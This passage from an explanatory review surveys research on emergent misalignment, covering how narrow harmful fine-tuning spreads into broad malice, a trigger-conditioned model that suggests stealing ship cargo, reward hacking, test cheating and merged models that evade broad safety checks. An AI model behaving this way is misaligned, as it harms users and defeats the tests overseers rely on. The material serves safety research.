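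The measured power was 2.001, so there was no flat direction. The total curvature along the eight directions was about seven times that along matched random ones. This need not contradict the noise result, because Nadaf's measurement describes the surroundings of the aligned model and the noise test describes those of the misaligned one. High curvature means that a small change in the weights changes behaviour a lot, which fits the finding that the general solution needs only a small change. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions.

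### Why "only if medical" is a costly rule

The general solution's lower loss is odd at first. Both models train only on medical questions, so giving harmful answers on other subjects does not reduce the loss.

One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model is at a disadvantage because it has to recognize a medical question before it gives bad advice, and its loss is high when it fails to. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer it was trained on a probability of 80%, for a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The narrow model gives that answer 85% when it recognizes the question, for a loss of 0.16, but only 0.1% when it doesn't, for a loss of 6.9. The narrow model has a lower loss on every question it recognizes, but if it misses more than about 0.9% of the questions, its average loss is higher.

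A critic replied that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat borderline ones as medical. That would lead to bad advice on some borderline questions, but it wouldn't make a model praise dictators. The critic suggested instead that training reaches a good version of a simple policy sooner than a good version of a complicated one. Another commenter pointed out that a model had written the training examples by following a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a short description of a character might reproduce them better than a conditional rule. The researchers had not tested these explanations against each other.

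Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, gives a similar account in an interview with Qureshi (2026), but attributes the simplicity to the character the model plays. An assistant who sabotages Python code but is scrupulously ethical about everything else would be a very strange person, and pretraining text contains few people like that. A generally malicious character is easier to find. Evans adds that this is not a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific, almost memorized behaviours.

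Evans also describes an experiment in which the model did learn the condition. Most of the recipes in the training data were normal, but the seafood recipes contained poisonous ingredients. The resulting model gave sensible answers to most questions, including how to make money quickly, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Unconditional malice would have fit the normal recipes poorly, so the model learned when to be malicious. Within that condition, though, the harm still spread from recipes to theft. Ordinary tests would miss a model like this, and its stability would not reveal the trigger.

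Researchers also disagree about whether a single internal "evil" direction causes the spread. Nadaf found that, before any harmful fine-tuning, persona-related activity in four unrelated fields overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared component throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Removing the shared component also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so it did not produce a narrow solution. This evidence comes from one model.

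Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general misalignment direction that transferred between different misaligned models. In their experiments, trained models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. On this view, the broad solution is more a learned behavior that weakens with distance from the training data than a new character.

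### Other training schedules and earlier stopping

If training can reach several low-loss solutions, a different route might lead to a better-aligned one. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a route in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which reports 29 learning-rate schedules for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some raised it again partway through, and some cycled it up and down, which might move the weights from one low-loss valley to another.

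They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The table gives the largest difference in alignment score within any such pair, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Number of test questions | General user questions | Harmfulness benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 200 (general) or 320 (harmfulness) | 4.1 | 1.5 |

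A real difference between solutions should persist as the number of questions grows. These differences shrank steadily, so most of the apparent advantage was probably chance. Across the runs, training loss on bad financial advice had a correlation of 0.84 with the alignment score on the 320 harmfulness questions, so models with lower loss tended to be more misaligned.

This search is weak, though, because the different schedules reached similar training losses and the runs may all have landed in the same valley of the loss landscape. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring sharpness to future work. They tried neither SAM nor weight averaging. The narrow medical models show that better-aligned solutions exist, but those solutions had a higher loss, so they don't conflict with this result.

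Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had more success by stopping training sooner. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code to control for the damage any fine-tuning might do. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs.

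For the open models, the researchers saved copies during training and found the last one in each run that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and misalignment rose sharply after that. OpenAI does not give customers copies of GPT-4o from partway through training, so for that model the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task skill.

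By contrast, all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping training early never avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill. They think this is because reckless medical advice is much closer to the harms their test covers, which agrees with the distance effect that Li and colleagues found.

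The two studies mostly agree, although Schreiber and Goldstein sound more hopeful. Zhang and colleagues held the training loss roughly fixed and found no better-aligned run, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein accepted a less complete fit to the data. A coding score can level off while the loss is still falling, and with insecure code, much of the harm seems to appear after that point. Financial advice is probably more like medical advice than like code, so early stopping might not have helped Zhang and colleagues much.

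The late arrival of the broad solution also fits the experiment in which narrow models drifted to the general solution once the penalty was removed. With insecure code, training seems to pass through a fairly narrow stage before a broad one. A developer who stops training in time avoids the broad solution, however stable it is. But a model that is "not significantly more misaligned" may still be unsafe. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of one of the two large models behaved much like the fully trained one.

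### How firmly the broad solution holds

A behavior that resists random noise may not resist further training, as Chen and colleagues found with refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its alignment.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory in which aligned and misaligned states are both easy to reverse. If p is the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, then in their simplest case one step of fine-tuning changes it in proportion to:

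p(1 − p) × (rebound + drive), where rebound = −pC⁺ + (1 − p)C⁻

The drive is the pull of the new training data. C⁺ and C⁻ measure how concentrated the model's aligned and misaligned answers are, with less varied answers giving larger values. If both are 0.5, the rebound is −0.4 for a model that is aligned 90% of the time and +0.4 for one that is aligned 10% of the time, so it pushes both back toward the middle with equal strength.

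This formula depends on how extreme the current behaviour is and how varied the answers are, not on whether the values are good or bad. Huang and colleagues observed such reversals in safety training and in emergent misalignment. They also found that a previously aligned model became aligned faster the second time, even after training in between had hidden the effect of the first alignment. Earlier values can therefore leave a trace that neither a behavioural test nor a noise test would detect.

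### Narrow training on good conduct

If breadth makes a solution stable, broad good values might be stable too. This would require the effects of narrow training on good conduct to generalize in the same way, and several experiments suggest that they do. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* gives a preliminary example in which training on well-aligned answers about bioethics improved answers about environmental policy.

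Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues ran a larger test with Mistral-7B in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026). They started from a version trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safe answers to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model wrote the safe answers, following one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, duty-based, virtue-based, or subordinate to human authority.

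Every narrow model became much safer on a general benchmark. Even the worst gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. The models also improved on types of requests that the researchers had removed from the training data, such as requests for misinformation.

More refusals could explain those results, so Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on consequentialist answers to requests about harassment or crime agreed more with utilitarian statements, and models trained on duty-based answers agreed less. So the models learned something more specific than a habit of refusing, although agreeing with a statement is weaker evidence of a value than acting on it.

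In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a more realistic mixture of data. They gave two models the same training except for 5% of it, which for one model consisted of health conversations with rewards for traits such as honesty and care about risk. That model scored better than the other on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and by 11.3 points on average over all 19. On coding problems that could not be solved honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the other model.

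In a related experiment, the conversations from many fields stayed the same, but ordinary rewards for helpfulness replaced the special rewards. The gains disappeared, so they had come from the special rewards. The model trained for good traits refused more often, but on the questions that both models answered, it still scored higher in 19 of 20 evaluations.

Evans expects good and bad conduct to spread in roughly symmetric ways, but sees a practical difference. Nearly any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a particular, detailed kind of good behaviour almost without exception, so a broad improvement can still fall well short of what they need.

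None of these studies measured the stability of good values by adding noise to the weights or rescaling the change, as Soligo and colleagues did for bad values. The closest evidence comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. One had already been through reinforcement learning for good traits in many fields, and the other had been through no reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale of 0 to 1.

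| Evaluation | No reinforcement learning | Trained for good traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving health advice, but the harm spread much less in the one trained for good traits. In that model, the same kind of data that usually leads to a broad solution led to a fairly narrow one, even without a drift penalty. Which solution training leads to may therefore depend on how firmly the model's other values are already established.

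The comparison can't show that the good traits were responsible, because the baseline had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might entrench a model's existing behaviour. Repeating the test against a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning would show whether the traits were responsible. Adding noise to both models' weights and then retesting their answers outside medicine would show whether the good values were also the flatter solution.

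## What averaging fine-tuned models does to their values

Random noise shows how much disturbance a model's behaviour can withstand, but weights rarely change at random in practice. Developers do often merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, which combines skills without further training. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested how merging affects broad misalignment. When they merged a misaligned model with another, the result depended mostly on whether the other model was misaligned too.

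### Merging two misaligned models

They used four misaligned models that other researchers had released: two versions of Qwen2.5-14B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. In each pair, one model had learned from bad medical advice and the other from risky financial advice. All the fine-tuning was in LoRA adapters, so a merge combines two small corrections (ΔW) and leaves the underlying model unchanged:

merged correction = (1 − λ) × ΔW_misaligned + λ × ΔW_partner

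The mixing weight λ runs from 0 (only the misaligned model) to 1 (only the partner). In the main experiments with harmless partners, the partner's correction was first rescaled to the size of the misaligned model's, so that a given λ meant the same amount of dilution each time.

They scored two kinds of harm separately. For narrow harm, they asked eight questions in the model's own field, and for broad misalignment, eight general questions. The two sets matched, so a general question from a bored user had a medical counterpart from a bored user in a hospital. A judge model then marked which answers were misaligned. The main measure is retention:

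retention = (merged model's rate − base model's rate) / (misaligned model's rate − base model's rate)

The base models gave no misaligned answers, so retention is the share of a model's original misalignment rate that remains after merging. A model whose rate falls from 40% to 10% has a retention of 25%. When both parents were misaligned, Zhou and Rodolà compared the merged model's rate with the weighted average of the parents' rates. The table shows the retention of broad misalignment.

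| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging the medical and financial models kept 83–96% of their broad misalignment at every mix tested, while an equal merge with a harmless model left about 1%. The variation across the rows with misaligned partners is probably chance, since each figure comes from about 480 answers.

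The models learned different things from the medical and financial data, but both generalized to the same broadly harmful behavior. Training each run on different data therefore doesn't guarantee that the runs will go wrong in different ways.

### Why a merged model can pass a broad check

When a harmful adapter was averaged with a harmless one, broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow harm the model had learned directly. In the Qwen medical model at λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the narrow harm. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of the 28 combinations of four models and seven mixes, and never significant in the other direction. Two more harmless adapters, one for mathematics and one for retrieval, gave the same pattern on the Llama models.

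Suppose the original model gave harmful answers to 40% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, roughly the rates in the earlier experiment on bad medical advice. After this merge, the rates would be 4% and 22%. A developer who asked eight general questions, once each, would see no harmful answers 72% of the time and might conclude that the model was safe. A developer who asked eight medical questions would see no harmful answers only 13% of the time, but one who doesn't know what the model was trained on may not think to ask them.

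Part of this gap could come from how retention is calculated, because when the underlying tendency weakens by the same amount, a lower starting rate tends to lose a larger share of itself. On the bell-curve scale that Mukherjee and colleagues used to compare fields, the fall in the medical rate from 60% to 22% corresponds to a fall in the general rate from 40% to about 10%. General retention would then be 25%, but the measured retention was 10%. With these starting rates, this effect would explain a little less than half of the gap.

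Zhou and Rodolà think this happens because the adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly than the broad misalignment. When they kept random subsets of an adapter's entries, without any averaging, narrow harm survived better than broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons. The size of the entries also mattered. In the Qwen medical model, keeping the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, while a random quarter preserved neither.

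These results qualify the earlier noise test, in which a broadly misaligned model was more stable on medical data than a narrow one. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed the Qwen medical model with a random adapter, it kept 67% of its narrow harm but only 38% of its broad misalignment. So under noise, a broadly misaligned model may keep giving bad medical advice while becoming less harmful on other subjects.

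A merged model with a low score may still have the broad tendency. In one control, the researchers shrank the adapter without adding a partner, and broad misalignment again faded first. Scaling the adapter back up would restore it. The dilution is harder to undo with a partner, but further fine-tuning might still strengthen whatever remains.

Without rescaling, a mix with just 10% of the retrieval adapter, which strongly favours aligned answers, eliminated both the narrow and the broad harm. The mathematics adapter, also without rescaling, left more of the narrow harm, so a developer would still have to test for both.

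### An ability that merging could not rebuild

Merging may also fail to reproduce traits that appear only when a model trains on several things together. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One of the merged oracles had learned to classify that activity, and the other to answer questions about the examined model's system prompt (its standing instructions). A joint oracle had trained on both tasks. They tested whether the oracles could extract a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had practised.

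The joint model found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither parent found it more than 9.5% of the time. Merges of the parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, even though the best of them kept 84% of the joint model's classification skill.

Part of the explanation is that, in Qwen3-8B, the joint model's correction pointed mostly in directions that no weighted average of the parents can reach. The best weighted combination of the parents' corrections accounted for only 37% of the squared length of the joint model's correction. With only the remainder applied, the model found no secret words. Adding the remainder gradually to the best combination raised accuracy almost linearly to 23.7%.

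Extracting a word is a skill, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about values. But if a good trait arose only from training on two values together, such as honesty and care for users, a developer could not rely on getting it by merging a model trained on one with a model trained on the other.

### How well the results fit the prediction

As the error decomposition predicts, broad misalignment survived averaging with a model that also had it and nearly disappeared after averaging with one that didn't. The decomposition doesn't explain why broad misalignment faded before narrow harm, since the harmless model had neither.

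Zhou and Rodolà also knew which models were harmful and could choose a harmless one to average with them. A developer may not have that advantage. If every run from a training procedure has the same flaw, none of those runs can serve as the harmless model.

The evidence is limited to experiments that merged small adapters rather than all the weights, and the misalignment tests covered only two model families. Researchers introduced the harmful behaviour deliberately, so it may be stronger and easier to detect than flaws that arise by accident. The scores depend on a judge model, though a human annotator agreed with it on 90% of 62 sampled answers. Zhou and Rodolà had to write their own finance questions to test the financial models, and they treat the medical results as the primary evidence.

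### Averaging reward models

Some researchers have used weight averaging to improve alignment. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of reward models, hoping to cancel out individual models' mistakes that a language model could learn to exploit.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model on the same preferences, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the exact starting checkpoint. They averaged the models' weights and used the resulting reward model to train a language model to summarize text. To check for reward hacking, they scored the summaries with a larger reward model that was not used in training. When they trained with a single reward model instead of an average, this score rose at first and then collapsed. Averaging delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Averaging ten models delayed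 the collapse longer than averaging six, but the score did not reach a higher peak.

A language model trained with the average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The AI system that judged these comparisons had also labelled the preferences used for training. The result therefore shows that averaging reproduced that system's preferences more faithfully, but it can't reveal flaws in those preferences.

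Ramé and colleagues also swapped 25% of the training labels. A reward model made by averaging weights fitted fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble that averaged the models' outputs, and it did better on new kinds of summary. They explain this by extending Lin and colleagues' two-layer model to many runs. In the extended model, if a share p of the runs learn a feature, its influence is proportional to p when averaging outputs and to p² when averaging weights.

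A feature that 90% of runs learn has 9 times the influence of one that 10% learn when outputs are averaged, and 81 times the influence when weights are averaged. Averaging weights therefore suppresses quirks that help a single run memorize bad labels. It would also suppress a subtle but correct standard that only a few runs learn, and preserve a crude one that they all learn. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on a summary's length, the average will probably do so too.

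### Averaging the trained models

In a follow-up, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, averaged the language models themselves during reinforcement learning. Each round has three stages:

1. Train several copies separately, with a KL penalty for drifting away from an anchor model. The anchor is a running average of the copy's own weights: at each step it becomes 99% of the old anchor and 1% of the current weights. The anchor follows the copy, so the constraint gradually loosens.
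2. Merge the copies. The changes from different runs were nearly at right angles to each other, so plain averaging of two of them would shrink the total change to about 71% of its length. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which keeps the length.
3. Move the merged model most of the way back toward the round's starting point. In the main experiments, the next round started from weights that kept 30% of the change.

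*WARP: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies* reports side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, another company's model, on a preference scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where a positive score favours the model under test. WARP scored 0.18 after three rounds, compared with 0.07 for a single training run with the moving anchor and 0.08 for Google's released Gemma model of the same size. Two further rounds brought no improvement. WARP also solved 66.8% of problems on a school mathematics benchmark, while the released Gemma model solved 55.6%. But WARP requires several training runs per round, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than averaging.

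WARP did not remove a flaw that the runs shared. Reward models often prefer longer answers, and models trained with WARP wrote longer answers after three rounds than after one, even at the same distance from the original model's behaviour. Ramé and colleagues then trained a run with a length penalty and merged it with an ordinary run. The merged model wrote shorter answers and also achieved a better balance between reward and drift from the original model.

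Models from separate runs could share a preference for long answers, even though their weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, because the same reward model had graded them all. A developer who checked only the angles between weight changes would miss this and think the runs were highly diverse. Changing the reward in one run made the models differ in the way that mattered for averaging.

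*Rewarded soups* (2023) averages models trained on different rewards, so that a developer can choose the balance between those rewards after training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) adds merging to repeated rounds of preference training to keep the model from specializing too far in one direction.

### Mixing in the model from before post-training

Post-training can make a model overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that Gemma 3 models' confidence on a difficult science test rose from around 40% to over 90% after post-training, without a matching gain in accuracy. Their remedy, which resembles WiSE-FT, merges the weights from before and after post-training.

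Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is always 90% confident but right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reasoning tasks (BBH) and the science test (GPQA).

| Test and model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *BBH* | | |
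| Before post-training | 46.5 | – |
| After post-training | 50.7 | 0.198 |
| Merge, 90% post-trained | 51.0 | 0.074 |
| *GPQA* | | |
| Before post-training | 31.5 | – |
| After post-training | 29.1 | 0.320 |
| Merge, 70% post-trained | 33.0 | 0.065 |

Both merges were slightly more accurate than either parent and much better calibrated than the post-trained model. Calibration is more closely related to honesty than most benchmark scores are, because an overconfident model misleads people about how much to trust it. A well-calibrated model can still pursue the wrong goal.

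The merge can also weaken good behaviour that the model learned only in post-training. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity increased as they moved the merge closer to the pretrained model, while hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. They note that no merged model was less safe than the pretrained model, but this is little reassurance to a developer who could use the safer post-trained model instead. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also reports that merging does not reliably reduce the forgetting of pretrained knowledge that post-training causes.

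### Adding and subtracting traits

Weight arithmetic goes further than averaging, since it can increase or reverse a change as well as dilute it. *Personality Vector* (2025) treats the difference between two sets of weights as a trait that can be added to a model:

θ_new = θ_base + α × φ

Here φ is the weight difference associated with a trait, such as extroversion, and α sets its strength. Setting α to −1 tests whether subtracting the difference produces the opposite trait. The researchers also tested whether they could change a character's traits, for example by making Beethoven more extroverted. They fine-tuned a Llama model to play a historical figure, then added 0.6 times the character's weight difference and 1.4 times the trait's to the base model.

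For values, the appeal is that a developer could strengthen a good trait or subtract a bad one without retraining. But the sum can only combine differences the developer already has, so it faces the same limit as the merged oracles. Subtracting a difference also removes everything else the fine-tuning changed in the same direction, including skills. Strengthening a change can also damage the model. When Hu and colleagues applied more than the full change from post-training, instead of only part of it, performance degraded catastrophically.

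### What developers average

Developers' technical reports from 2026 describe averaging both before and during post-training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of pretraining, with more weight on the recent ones, and attributes the result to lower variance and a flatter region of the loss. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that an equal average of 13 late checkpoints had the best overall rank in its tests, but the developers saw trade-offs between measures and kept a single checkpoint as their main base model.

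The mixed results may depend on how much the checkpoints differ. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (2026) reports that averaging consistently helps while the learning rate is stable, but the gains shrink sharply once the rate starts to fall and the checkpoints become more alike. This fits the decomposition, since averaging similar checkpoints cancels little.

*Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik chatbot whose developers merged their instruction-tuned model with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3. They tried shares of Gemma from 5% to 90% and scored each version on Tajik benchmarks. The choice of share could affect the chatbot's values as well as its language ability. In Zhou and Rodolà's Qwen medical model, raising the share of the harmless model it was merged with from 10% to 40% cut the retention of broad misalignment from 78% to 10%. A good value that only one of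 the original models holds might fade just as steeply. Language benchmarks would not show this, but measuring refusals, flattery and honesty in both original models and in each merged version would.

### Why merged models tend to share their flaws

Merging works best under conditions that also make shared flaws likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor in making language models mergeable. They give a bound for the equal average of two trained models:

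loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (S/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

S is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models, which a shared starting point keeps small. Halving the distance cuts the maximum increase in loss from merging to a quarter, and a flatter loss reduces it too. But the bound concerns only the loss, so it applies to two models with the same bad goal as well as to two good ones.

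Post-training runs at one company often share more than a starting model. If they use the same preference data and graders, they will tend to learn the same preference for flattery or long answers, and averaging is unlikely to remove it even if the runs use different random seeds or learning rates. Using different data may not be enough either, as the medical and financial models showed. To remove a flaw by averaging, a developer needs at least one run without it, such as WARP's run with the length penalty, and has to know about the flaw to train that run.
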